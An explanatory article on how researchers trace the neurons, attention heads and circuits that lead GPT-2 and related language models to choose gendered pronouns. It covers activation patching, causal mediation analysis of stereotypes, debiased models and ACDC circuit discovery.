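# Pronoun resolution and gender agreement circuits in language models

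## What must a language model work out to choose a pronoun?

Pronoun resolution means working out whom or what a pronoun such as "she" or "they" refers to. Gender agreement means matching the form of one word to the gender of another, as English speakers do when they follow "my brother" with "he". Language models, the programs behind chatbots, do both when they predict text. They learn to do so by training on very large amounts of writing, without rules from programmers. Since 2020, researchers have searched these models for the internal parts responsible, partly to learn how the models handle grammar and partly because they tend to follow "nurse" with "she". If a small set of parts produces that tendency, developers might be able to change those parts and leave the rest alone.

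A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. A fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities. The model chooses a pronoun by giving it a higher logit than the other pronouns at the end of the prompt. What it must work out to do this depends heavily on the prompt.

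### Reading a gender, guessing one, finding the right person

The prompt "So Sarah is a really nice person, isn't" stops just before the pronoun of a tag question. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues used prompts like this in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), taking them from an earlier study of GPT-2 small. Sarah is the only person in the sentence, so the pronoun must refer to her. The model has to infer a gender from her name and use it several words later to choose the pronoun.

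"The nurse said that" doesn't specify the nurse's gender, so "he", "she" and "they" are all correct continuations. If a model still scores "she" far above "he", the preference comes from an association between nursing and women in the training text.

When a sentence mentions two people, the model must also favour one of them before it can use gender to choose a pronoun. Both names in "Sarah lent Dave an umbrella because" carry a clear gender, but the text could continue with "he had forgotten his" or "she had a spare one". In linguistics, a pronoun's antecedent is the earlier expression it refers back to. Coreference is the relation between expressions that refer to the same person or thing.

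An antecedent is a piece of text, and its referent is the person it refers to. Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, distinguishes the two because a pronoun can have a referent without any antecedent nearby. In one example, a Reddit user complains that "them" keeps posting on social media without answering emails. Readers can tell that "them" is a single person only from an earlier comment in the thread, which mentions an artist.

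A model could do well on the Sarah prompt without keeping track of people, since any mechanism that made "she" more likely after a female name would be enough. On the umbrella prompt, the same mechanism would make both "she" and "he" more likely.

### Factual, stereotypical and grammatical gender

Factual gender is part of a word's meaning, as in "woman" or "brother". Stereotypical gender is what a reader or a model infers from a social association, as in "nurse" followed by "she" or "pilot" followed by "he". *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026), a benchmark that tests models on both, uses these terms for what linguists call lexical and social gender.

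Factual gender can apply even when a sentence refers to no particular person. Cao and Daumé (2019), in *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution*, give the example "Every son loves his parents", where "his" follows from the word "son". They contrast it with "My cousin is a librarian", from which many people infer that the cousin is a woman, though neither noun specifies gender.

The line between knowledge and stereotype is less sharp for names than for words like "sister". Veloso and Schütze treat names as factual, as most of the field does, but concede that this assumption can be wrong. Cao and Daumé object to inferring a person's gender from the pronoun that usually goes with their name. People can change their pronouns, and some men who perform in drag are "she" on stage and "he" off it. A model also learns to associate "Sarah" with a gender from text, just as it does "nurse", though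 the association is much stronger for "Sarah".

Grammatical gender is a noun class that other words must agree with. The French noun "table" is feminine, and so is "personne", even when it refers to a man. Most linguists regard English as having no grammatical gender, so a mechanism found on English prompts may be unrelated to how a model picks a French article.

In English, evidence about a person's gender comes from cues in the context. In experiments on human readers, Cao and Daumé remove four kinds of cue: pronouns, names, gendered nouns such as "sister", and terms of address such as "Mrs.".

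### Where "they" fits in

Hartmann distinguishes between plural "they", for a group; generic singular "they", as in "any expert worth their salt"; and specific singular "they", for a particular person whose gender is non-binary or unknown to the reader.

The model needs different information for each use of "they". For the plural, it must establish that the text has introduced a group. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (Dang, Nouwen and Poesio, 2026) starts from the example "John and Mary came to the shop. They bought some milk." The gender of John and Mary is irrelevant here. If a text has established that one non-binary character uses "they", the model must retrieve that fact, just as it would for a character who uses "he" or "she". When a person's gender is unknown, the model has no such fact to retrieve and can use "they" to avoid guessing.

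*Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs* (2025) reports that English models gave "he", rather than "they", the highest probability after a gender-neutral singular antecedent. Recent models do much better at classifying finished sentences. Hartmann asked more than 40 configurations of language models to sort 174 uses of "they" from Reddit into the three categories. The best, Kimi K3, got 94.5% right, though it was significantly weaker on specific singular "they" than on the plural. The models worked from written definitions of the categories, so the result is weak evidence of which pronoun they would produce unprompted.

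Many studies score a model by subtracting its logit for "he" from its logit for "she", but this difference can stay the same when the model shifts towards "they". In their pronoun tests, Veloso and Schütze record the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they" separately.

### The parts of a transformer

These models are transformers, which stack layers with the same structure. GPT-2 small has 12. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the design in terms of a residual stream, a running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. The vector starts as a representation of the token itself and has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits for the next token.

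Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP, or feed-forward block. Attention heads copy information from earlier token positions to the current one, and GPT-2 small has 12 of them per layer. Each head computes weights that determine which positions it copies from, and separately computes what it copies. The MLP transforms the vector at each position separately. Its hidden units are called neurons, and it typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

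On the Sarah prompt, the vector at the last position initially contains no information about "Sarah". An MLP works on a single position, so at least one attention head has to move that information there, either directly or through positions in between. An MLP at an earlier position can change the information before a head moves it, for instance by turning a representation of the name into one from which "female" is easier to read.

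### Activation patching

To find out which components matter, researchers intervene on them. The basic method is activation patching: they replace a component's activation (the numbers it outputs) in one run with its activation from a run on a different prompt, and see how the output changes. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs, which look like this for the name prompt:

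1. Run the model on "So Sarah is a really nice person, isn't" and save the activations.
2. Run it on "So Dave is a really nice person, isn't" and record the logits.
3. Run it on the Dave prompt again, but overwrite the output of one attention head with the output saved from the Sarah run. Everything after that head recomputes as usual.

The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "she" minus the logit of "he". The numbers in this table are invented for illustration:

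| Run | "she" | "he" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah prompt | 15.0 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Dave prompt | 12.5 | 14.5 | −2.0 |
| Dave prompt with one head's output from the Sarah run | 12.6 | 13.1 | −0.5 |

The two prompts lie 5.0 apart, and the patch moved the Dave run 1.5 of the way towards the Sarah run. Zhang and Nanda express this as a share:

share restored = (patched − Dave) ÷ (Sarah − Dave) = (−0.5 + 2.0) ÷ (3.0 + 2.0) = 0.30

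A share of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it restored the full difference. In causal mediation analysis, the statistical framework behind the method, the shift of 1.5 is the head's indirect effect, meaning the part of the input's effect on the output that passes through that head.

The patched model still prefers "he", but "he" is now only about 1.6 times as probable as "she", down from about seven times before the patch. A researcher who only counted correct pronouns would have missed the head. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend the logit difference partly for this reason. The logit difference also ignores components that raise both pronouns equally. They warn, though, that it can improve because the wrong answer's logit fell. That happened here, as only the separate logits in the table show, with "he" falling by 1.4 and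 "she" rising by only 0.1. The head might carry a signal against "he", or the patch might have disturbed the Dave run in some less interesting way. More prompts would be needed to tell which.

Putting Sarah activations into the Dave run tests whether a component is sufficient to bring "she" back, while putting Dave activations into the Sarah run tests whether it is necessary for keeping "she". If the second patch lowers the Sarah run only from 3.0 to 2.6, or 8% of the gap, one explanation is that another head carries the same information and makes up for the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda also describe the opposite case, in which two components must work together and restoring either one alone has no effect. A patched component may therefore hold part of the needed information even when the output doesn't change. *PatchLens* (2026), which explains the method to non-experts, overlooks this when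 it treats an unchanged output as a sign that the information was elsewhere.

### The contrast prompt sets the question

Patching can only find components whose activations differ between the two prompts. With Sarah and Dave, it finds those that respond differently to a typically female and a typically male name. Conmy and colleagues instead used a contrasting prompt like "That person is a really great friend, isn't", which contains no name. A component that responds to any name, male or female, may show up in that comparison but not in the one between Sarah and Dave. If Emma replaced Dave, the logit difference would hardly change between the prompts, so there would be almost nothing to restore. None of these pairs would reveal the components that make the model predict a pronoun after "isn't".

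The nurse prompt needs even more care. Replacing "nurse" with "pilot" compares two stereotypes, but "man" is male by definition, so a component that stands out when "man" is the replacement may just be one that handles that word.

### Carrying a signal and computing it

Suppose the head in the worked example is in layer 10. Its saved output reflects everything the model did with "Sarah" in earlier layers. An MLP in layer 2 may have worked out the gender from the name, and the head may only have moved the result to the end of the sentence. Patching the head would still restore part of the preference for "she". Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching a late component can restore a behaviour even though the earlier components it depends on keep their wrong values. We can therefore conclude from a share of 0.30 that information about the difference between Sarah and Dave passes through the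 head, but not where the model computed that information.

Path patching helps to determine whether the head acts on the output directly or through later heads. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced this variant in *Interpretability in the Wild*. It restricts the patch to one route between components. To test the direct route, a researcher inserts the head's activation from the Sarah run but holds later heads at their values from the Dave run. If the shift shrinks from 1.5 to 0.2 (again, invented numbers), the head works mainly through later heads. The researcher then patches the routes into those heads one at a time.

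Studies differ on what counts as direct. Wang and colleagues let the signal pass through later MLPs, whereas Dang and colleagues describe restoring all later components to their original values. The two procedures can give different results for pronouns, where an MLP might do part of the computation.

### Ablation, circuits and faithfulness

Ablation removes a component's contribution. The simplest version sets the component's activation to zero. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from this, perhaps because later components rely on the activation having its usual average size. They preferred to replace the activation with its average over a set of similar prompts, which removes information that varies between the prompts and keeps what they share. On the tag questions, averaging over male and female names would remove the gender but preserve the fact that a name occurred. A third option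 is to insert the activation from another input, as in patching.

Researchers use ablation to test a circuit, a subset of a model's components and connections that they propose as the explanation of one behaviour. They ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the full model's behaviour remains. That is the circuit's faithfulness. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) gives a common formula, in which the score could be a logit difference:

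faithfulness = (circuit alone − everything ablated) ÷ (full model − everything ablated)

A value of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model. Wang and colleagues used a simpler ratio for the circuit of 26 heads in GPT-2 small that completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The full model's average logit difference was 3.56, and the circuit alone reached 87% of that.

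Such figures depend on the kind of ablation. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tested circuits for completing Python documentation. These circuits were found by replacing activations with ones from other prompts. When average activations were used instead, two circuits' accuracy fell to 0.00, while another still scored 0.92.

A faithful circuit can also be incomplete. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the heads that normally copy the name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) shows that this compensation can reverse a ranking of heads by importance. In the same circuit, patching the main heads as a group reduced the logit difference by 0.14, while patching the backups reduced it by 0.74. When the researchers averaged over runs in which some later heads stayed at their original values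 and could not compensate, the reductions were 1.16 for the main heads and 0.60 for the backups.

For the same reason, the shares restored by separate patches can't simply be added. If one head restores 30% of the gap between Sarah and Dave and another restores 25%, together they may restore more or less than 55%. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that patching one component at a time generally cannot establish whether a head's effect would stay the same if an earlier head changed. When they changed both heads in one connection of Wang and colleagues' circuit, the later head's effect moved by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size. The later head's effect was therefore nearly independent of the earlier head in that case, but each pronoun circuit needs its own test.

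## Which neurons and attention heads push GPT-2 towards a stereotyped pronoun?

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) were the first to look for these neurons and attention heads by intervening on them. Their study, *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, covers five sizes of GPT-2, a family of language models from 2019. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of the field, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) credit the study with popularising causal methods for studying the insides of neural networks.

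Before Vig and colleagues' work, researchers mostly either trained a separate classifier to read a property such as gender from a model's activations, or tested the model's predictions on carefully chosen sentences without looking inside it. A classifier can show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Vig and colleagues combined the two approaches by changing activations and measuring how the predictions changed.

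### Direct and indirect effects

Suppose a drug treats a disease but also causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, and aspirin has its own effect on the disease. The drug therefore acts on the disease both directly and through aspirin, which is the mediator. The example comes from *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013), a paper first published in 2001, which separates three quantities:

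- The total effect is the change in patients' health when they get the drug.
- The direct effect is the change when they get the drug but take only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it.
- The indirect effect is the change when they don't get the drug but take as much aspirin as they would have taken with it.

Researchers can compute all three effects in a language model because they can run it on the same sentence any number of times, whereas a clinical trial can't observe the same patient both with and without the drug. In Vig and colleagues' study, a change to the prompt corresponds to the drug, and the outcome is the model's preference between two pronouns. The mediator is a neuron, an attention head or a group of either.

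### The nurse example in numbers

The study measures bias as a ratio of probabilities:

y = p(anti-stereotypical pronoun) ÷ p(stereotypical pronoun)

For the prompt "The nurse said that", y is the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she". A value below 1 means the model favors the stereotyped pronoun, "she", and a value of 1 means the two are equally likely. The logarithm of y is the logit difference, which is the logit of "he" minus the logit of "she".

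The intervention, which the researchers call set-gender, replaces the profession with a word whose factual gender goes against the stereotype. "Nurse" becomes "man", and "doctor" becomes "woman". For the nurse prompt, the effects are:

total effect = y(man) ÷ y(nurse) − 1

direct effect = y(man, with the component kept at its "nurse" value) ÷ y(nurse) − 1

indirect effect = y(nurse, with the component set to its "man" value) ÷ y(nurse) − 1

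Vig and colleagues average each effect over all prompts. To measure the indirect effect, they patch activations from the "man" run into the "nurse" run and score the result using a ratio. In the table below, the first two rows are the study's example and the last two are invented.

| Run | "he" | "she" | y | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The nurse said that" | 3.1% | 22.4% | 0.14 | |
| "The man said that" | 31.5% | 2.4% | 13.1 | total: 92.6 |
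| Nurse prompt, some neurons set to their "man" values | 4.0% | 20.0% | 0.20 | indirect: 0.43 |
| Man prompt, the same neurons kept at their "nurse" values | 27.6% | 3.0% | 9.2 | direct: 64.7 |

After "nurse", the model gives "she" about seven times the probability of "he". After "man", it gives "he" about 13 times the probability of "she". A total effect of 92.6 means that y rose to nearly 94 times its original value.

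### Does the effect grow with the model?

Vig and colleagues made 2,873 prompts for the neuron experiments by combining 169 professions with 17 templates, such as "The nurse said that" and "The nurse cried because". They checked each template by inserting "woman" and "man". After "woman", "she" was between 2.5 and 45.1 times as likely as "he", depending on the template. Because the ratio varies so much even when the gender is certain, they measured proportional changes rather than differences.

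The attention experiments used Winobias and Winogender, two existing sets of sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. The table gives the total effects.

| Model | Parameters | Professions | Winobias, filtered | Winobias, all sentences | Winogender, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 distil | 82 million | 130.9 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-2 small | 117 million | 112.3 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
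| GPT-2 medium | 345 million | 116.0 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 96.9 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| GPT-2 xl | 1,558 million | 225.2 | 1.05 | 0.66 | 0.34 |

A copy of GPT-2 small with random weights had a total effect of only 0.12 on the professions, so the large effects come from training. Vig and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to gender bias. The Winobias results support this, but on the professions only the largest model has a clearly larger effect. The filter inflates the Winobias and Winogender figures because it removes every sentence with a negative effect and the quarter of positive-effect sentences with the smallest effects. Without the filter, the effect on Winobias still tends to increase with model size.

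The logarithm of the total effect correlated moderately with human ratings of how gendered each profession is, at 0.35 to 0.45 depending on the model. In GPT-2 small, the average effect was 129.4 for stereotypically female professions and 15.2 for stereotypically male ones. The researchers suggest that stereotypes about women's jobs are stronger. The size of the gap is uncertain, however, because these averages are hard to reconcile with the overall average of 112.3, which is close to the female figure even though the list has 29 female professions and well over 100 male ones.

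The researchers also ran a version for "they", in which "person" replaced the profession. After "The X said that", GPT-2 distil gave "they" a probability of 0.2% to 4.2%, compared with 1.1% to 31.8% for "he". Total effects in the four smaller models were between 7.5 and 12.5. The test can't separate singular from plural "they", because "they" in "The accountant said that they" might refer to other people.

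### Neurons

Vig and colleagues use "neuron" for each number in the vector that represents a word at a given layer. GPT-2 small has 768 of these neurons per layer, which are distinct from the 3,072 hidden units in each layer's MLP. The researchers intervened on the neurons only at the position of the word naming the profession.

The strongest effects came from the first layer and from the word embeddings, the vectors that the model looks up for each token before the first layer. Effects then fell sharply, apart from a small rise in the middle layers. The researchers also ranked the neurons of GPT-2 small by individual effect and found that patching the top 4% together, a few hundred neurons, matched the effect of patching all of them. Of these top neurons, 57% came from the embeddings and the first layer.

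This pattern partly results from the design. Replacing the whole embedding of "nurse" with that of "man" is the same as changing the word in the prompt, so it must produce the total effect. A change to the profession's vector in a late layer can affect the pronoun only if an attention head in a later layer copies it to the end of the prompt. If earlier heads have already copied the gender, the change comes too late to affect the pronoun.

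The sharp fall after the embeddings also seems to be particular to GPT-2. Vig and colleagues tested five other language models of the time, and none had quite the same pattern. In Transformer-XL, the effects rose steadily over the first third of the layers. The researchers had no convincing explanation for these differences. For "they", even GPT-2 medium had effects spread fairly evenly across its layers, which the researchers took as a sign that it had not learned a distinct representation of gender-neutral reference.

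Many neurons push the ratio the opposite way from this 4%, so patching every neuron gives a net effect that a few strong ones can match. The 4% figure therefore doesn't show that the other 96% do nothing. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, repeated the professions test with a method that searches for neurons with a large joint effect. In GPT-2 small, they treated the 768 outputs of each MLP as its neurons. Using at most 10% of these, they reached an effect of 1,320, more than ten times the effect of replacing the word itself. Choosing neurons by their individual effects gave only 127.

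No ordinary prompt in this test has such an effect, so choosing neurons this way may show more about how far the model can be pushed than about how it normally works. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the same framework to models that process images, and it similarly describes its results as responses to replaced activations rather than natural causal pathways.

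Vig and colleagues also argue that neurons amplify each other. In GPT-2 small, the effects of patching neurons one at a time added up to 4.0, whereas patching them all together gave 112.3. Much of this gap could arise without any interaction between neurons, because effects on a ratio multiply. For example, if 40 neurons each raise y by 10%, their individual effects add up to 4.0, but together they multiply y by 1.1⁴⁰, or about 45, which is an effect of 44. Each neuron in this example adds 0.095 to the logit difference whether or not the others have changed.

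### Attention heads

The attention experiments use prompts like "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" is natural if "she" is the nurse, while "was screaming" fits better if "she" is the farmer. The measure y is the probability of "was screaming" divided by the probability of "was caring", and the intervention changes "she" to "he".

The prompt already contains the pronoun, so these experiments identify heads that help connect a pronoun to a person. They don't directly show which heads make the model predict "she" after "nurse". The researchers replaced only the attention weights from the pronoun to the earlier words, which changes which words a head copies information from. In Winogender, one person has a named occupation and the other is a participant, such as a customer. The researchers had no gender statistics for participants and assumed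 that the participant's gender stereotype was the opposite of the occupation's.

The heads with the largest indirect effects were in the middle layers. In GPT-2 small, Vig and colleagues added heads to a group one at a time, each time choosing the one that most increased the group's joint effect. On Winobias, changing just ten of the 144 heads was enough to match the effect of changing all of them, and the first six chosen came from layers 4 and 5.

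Three heads had the largest individual effects. Head 10 in layer 5 attends to the person who fits the stereotype, such as the nurse for "she" and the farmer for "he". Head 8 in the same layer attends to the words just after that person, and head 6 in layer 4 attends to the other person. Vig had linked head 10 to coreference in 2019 by inspecting visualisations of its attention.

Other methods found important heads in other layers. When Yan and colleagues selected 20% of the heads in GPT-2 small, both their own search and the step-by-step one favoured the first layer. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that Chintam and colleagues (2023), who masked heads instead, found GPT-2's gender-bias heads mostly in the last four layers. The importance of the middle layers has thus been shown only for one measure and one kind of sentence. We also can't compare this result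 directly with the early layers that stood out for neurons, because the neuron experiments used different prompts and measured a different outcome.

Across the GPT-2 models, the sum of the heads' individual effects differed from their joint effect by only 0.7% to 11.3%, so Vig and colleagues conclude that the heads work mostly independently. This doesn't hold for every model. In Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, Yan and colleagues got an effect of 0.28 on Winobias from the 10% of heads with the largest individual effects, but 0.75 from an equally large group chosen jointly. In Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, the two methods gave almost identical results.

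### When do the direct and indirect effects add up?

When the researchers changed all heads together, the indirect effect was larger than the direct effect in every model except GPT-2 distil, so in those models most of the effect of swapping the pronoun passed through the attention weights. The rest affected the output in other ways. For example, "he" might make "was caring" less likely than "she" does, whatever occupations the sentence mentions.

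The direct and indirect effects also added up to roughly the total effect, which they don't always do. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when given a drug that works only in combination with aspirin. The drug's direct effect is zero because it does nothing without aspirin. If aspirin alone doesn't help either, the indirect effect is also zero, even though giving the patient the drug cures them.

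The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect if changing the mediator makes the same difference with and without the treatment. Vig and colleagues checked this condition for every head on every Winobias sentence by plotting one difference against the other. The fitted line had a slope of 1.04, close to the ideal value of 1, with some scatter (R² = 0.78).

The small size of the effects helps too. If the two routes multiply the ratio independently, then:

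total effect = direct effect + indirect effect + (direct effect × indirect effect)

With effects of 0.10 and 0.14, the last term is only 0.014. In the nurse table, where the effects are 64.7 and 0.43, it is about 28. The sum can therefore be accurate for attention heads and far off for neurons even if neither group contains any interactions. When the researchers patch all neurons, including the embeddings, the indirect effect equals the total effect by definition, and the direct effect is zero.

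### Debiased versions of GPT-2

Jeoung and Diesner (2022), in *What Changed?*, applied the same analysis to GPT-2 small after further training intended to reduce bias. One method, counterfactual data augmentation, trains the model on text with swapped genders, so that a sentence about "her study" also becomes one about "his study". The other, dropout, randomly switches off parts of the network during training, which can weaken associations between words. They also trained some versions to detect toxic comments in the Jigsaw dataset.

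| Version of GPT-2 small | Total effect |
|---|---|
| Original | 2.87 |
| Counterfactual data augmentation | 2.05 |
| Dropout | 1.86 |
| Toxicity training only | 0.12 |
| Counterfactual data augmentation, then toxicity training | 0.12 |
| Dropout, then toxicity training | 0.09 |

These figures are useful only for comparing the versions with each other. Vig and colleagues found an effect of 112.3 for the original model, and using four templates instead of 17 may not fully explain the difference. The 2.87 is also lower than both of Jeoung and Diesner's separate averages, 3.96 for male professions and 30.23 for female professions.

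In every version, the neurons with the largest effects were in the first two layers, counting the embeddings as a layer. The effects there also changed most after further training. Jeoung and Diesner suggest that the associations behind gender bias may originate in these layers. However, the design of the intervention favours early layers, so we would also expect this result if the associations were spread more widely.

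The top attention heads were in layer 0 in the original model, layers 1 and 5 after counterfactual data augmentation, layer 10 after toxicity training alone, and layer 0 again after both kinds of training. Jeoung and Diesner conclude that debiasing and further training may change how heads behave. But Vig and colleagues had found the main heads of the same original model in layers 4 and 5, so some of the variation may come from the measurement.

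Models with a smaller total effect weren't always less biased on other tests. CrowS-Pairs measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to its counterpart. For the gender sentences, the original GPT-2 small did this 56.9% of the time. Counterfactual data augmentation reduced this to 55.0%. Dropout reduced the total effect more than augmentation did, but raised the CrowS-Pairs score to 57.6%.

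### Why a large effect doesn't make a neuron a "bias neuron"

A model that assigns "he" and "she" equal probability after "nurse" has no gender stereotype about nurses. But if it makes "he" 13.1 times as likely as "she" after "man", its total effect is still 13.1 ÷ 1 − 1 = 12.1. For a total effect of zero, the ratio of "he" to "she" would have to be the same after "man" as after "nurse". The very low figures after toxicity training might therefore mean that the model became worse at using the gender of "man" and "woman", rather than less biased.

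In the original nurse example, replacing "nurse" with "man" shifts the logit difference by about 4.55 in favour of "he". Only 1.98 of this is the distance from the model's stereotyped preference to equal odds, and the other 2.57 is its correct preference for "he" after "man".

The same problem applies to each neuron. Its indirect effect might be large because its value for "nurse" favours "she", which contributes to the stereotype, or only because its value for "man" favours "he", which doesn't. The neuron might also represent gender in general and affect the pronoun in the same way for "nurse" as for "sister". The indirect effect is a single number, so we can't use it to distinguish these cases.

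Vig and colleagues didn't test replacing "sister" with "brother", which would show whether the same neurons matter when no stereotype is involved. Veloso and Schütze criticise earlier work on gender for often failing to separate stereotype from factual gender, and their own tests found a large overlap between the two. Mueller and colleagues note that individual neurons often respond to several apparently unrelated things, so a neuron that affects pronouns may have other roles.

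The attention experiments avoid part of this problem. In an unbiased model, changing "she" to "he" shouldn't affect whether the pronoun refers to the nurse or the farmer, so a large total effect is better evidence of a stereotype. But the heads involved may not be specific to stereotypes. Head 10 in layer 5 might connect "she" to "nurse" the same way it would correctly connect "she" to "woman" in a sentence about a woman and a man.

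## How does GPT-2 small get from a name to "he" or "she"?

The nurse prompts make it hard to separate a stereotype from the model's general handling of gender. Prompts with a name and no occupation partly avoid this problem. *Identifying a Preliminary Circuit for Predicting Gendered Pronouns in GPT-2 Small* (Mathwin, Corlouer and colleagues, 2023), which began as a weekend hackathon project, uses such prompts to study how information about the name reaches the end of "So Sarah is a really nice person, isn't", where the model has to predict a pronoun. Vig and colleagues had measured the effects of neurons and heads, but this project also looked for the connections between components. Conmy and colleagues, who developed the search method, describe the resulting circuit in their own paper.

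### Removing connections one at a time

The dataset contains 100 tag questions with names such as Sarah and Dave, and contrasting prompts like "That person is a really great friend, isn't". *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) reuses the project's templates and reports that the original notebook used only five examples, so the first version of the circuit may rest on much less data.

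The search method is ACDC, short for Automatic Circuit DisCovery. It treats the model as a network in which a connection, or edge, runs to each component from every earlier component whose output it can receive. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges even without distinguishing between token positions, far too many to test by hand. For the pronoun task, the researchers did distinguish positions, giving "Sarah", "is", "person", "isn" and "'t" separate places in the network (GPT-2 splits "isn't" into two tokens) and grouping the remaining words together.

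They also split each attention head's input into a query, a key and a value. The query and key together determine where the head copies from, and the value determines what it copies.

ACDC works backwards from the output:

1. Start with the whole network.
2. Take the component closest to the output and cut one of its incoming edges, replacing what passes along it with the activation from the "That person" prompt.
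3. Compare the new next-token probabilities with those of the full model. Conmy and colleagues usually do this with the KL divergence, a number that is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart.
4. If the cut raises the divergence by less than a chosen threshold, make it permanent. Otherwise, restore the edge.
5. Do the same for the component's other incoming edges, then move on to the next component.

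The threshold for the pronoun circuit was 0.05. If the divergence were 0.30, ACDC would accept a cut that raised it to 0.33 and reject one that raised it to 0.40. Mathwin and colleagues originally scored their circuits with a variant of the logit difference, but the search works the same way with either measure.

ACDC keeps earlier cuts in place while it tests the next edge, so small losses can accumulate. Twenty cuts that each raise the divergence by 0.03 would all pass the test, but together they would raise it by 0.6.

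The circuit ACDC finds also depends on the order in which it tests components. Conmy and colleagues built a tiny model with two heads, either of which was enough to produce the output. ACDC cut the first head it tested, because the other still produced the output, and then kept the second. If two heads in GPT-2 small both carried Sarah's gender to the end of the sentence, the circuit might include only one of them. ACDC also tends to miss components that work against the model's answer, such as a head that lowers the score of "she" after a female name.

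### The route through "is"

The circuit ACDC found has a clear order. Conmy and colleagues number the layers from 0 to 11, so head 4.3 is head 3 in layer 4.

| Position | Components | Role in the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| "Sarah" | Head 0.4 and MLP 0 | Read the embedding of the name |
| "Sarah" | MLPs 3 and 5 | Process the information about the name further |
| "is" | Heads 4.3 and 6.0 | Copy information from the name to "is" |
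| "is" | MLP 7 | Has more incoming connections than any other component |
| "'t" | Heads 9.7 and 10.9 | Copy information from "is" to the end of the prompt |
| "'t" | MLPs 10 and 11 | Have the largest direct effect on the output |

Head 0.4 attends from the name to the name itself, so it changes the vector there without moving information between words. Head 6.0 can use the outputs of both MLP 3 and MLP 5, but head 4.3 can use only the output of MLP 3 because MLP 5 comes after it in the network.

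Surprisingly, the gender information passes through "is", a word that doesn't indicate gender and is the same in every prompt. By layer 7, the vector at "is" contains information about the name, and the heads that supply the final position read it from there. A head at the end of the prompt could instead copy the gender directly from "Sarah", since it can attend to any earlier word. A saliency map, which estimates how much each input word influences the output, could show that "Sarah" matters, but not that the information passes through MLP 7 at "is".

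Conmy and colleagues describe the stop as early evidence of a "summarization motif", in which a model collects information from earlier words at a later token, even if that token has little meaning of its own. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues discuss this pattern in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023).

The grammar of tag questions might explain why the model uses "is". The tag repeats the verb and the subject of the main clause, as in "Sarah is a nice person, isn't she?" A head that finds the verb matching "isn't" would also find the subject's gender if earlier heads had stored it at that verb. But the model might also store the gender at "is" because knowing the subject helps to predict many of the words that could follow. Tag questions alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

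### Why the MLPs matter so much

Wang and colleagues used seven classes of attention heads to explain how GPT-2 small completes a prompt ending in "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". That name appears earlier in the prompt, so a head can copy it to the output once the model has determined which name to use.

For the tag questions, the model has to associate "Sarah" with a gender and then turn that gender into a pronoun, because the prompt doesn't contain "she" for it to copy. MLPs can do this kind of conversion, whereas attention heads mainly move the result. The circuit fits this account, as it has important MLPs at the name, at "is" and just before the output. But it doesn't show exactly where each conversion happens, so MLP 7 could be turning a name into a gender, combining gender with information about the verb, or doing something else.

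In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied the same task in Pythia, a family of models with saved copies from throughout training. They used 70 prompts and replaced the name with one of the opposite gender, instead of "That person". They confirmed that MLPs also dominate the task in these models, with little activity from attention heads.

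Their results also suggest that we shouldn't put too much weight on the exact component numbers. At each stage of training, they looked for the smallest circuit that reached at least 80% of the full model's performance. The components of the pronoun circuit could change considerably even late in training, while the models still performed the task well. In the circuit for completing "gave a drink to", individual heads changed roles but the overall method stayed the same. Tigges and colleagues didn't test whether this is also true of the pronoun circuit.

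*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) gives some idea of which MLPs and attention heads matter for this task in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. In the first 20 layers, its search kept only the MLPs in layers 0 to 5 and 31 attention heads, 25 of them in layers 13 to 19. We would expect this pattern if early MLPs process the name and later heads move the result, but the counts don't show what any component does.

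### Checking a preliminary circuit

As ACDC makes more cuts, more of the network receives activations from the "That person" prompt, which might change how a head behaves. Mathwin and colleagues also examined the heads' attention in runs of GPT-2 small with nothing replaced. Head 0.4 attended from the name to itself, heads 4.3 and 6.0 from "is" to the name, and heads 9.7 and 10.9 from the end of the prompt to "is". They also used path patching on intermediate components, which provided further evidence that the route through "is" matters.

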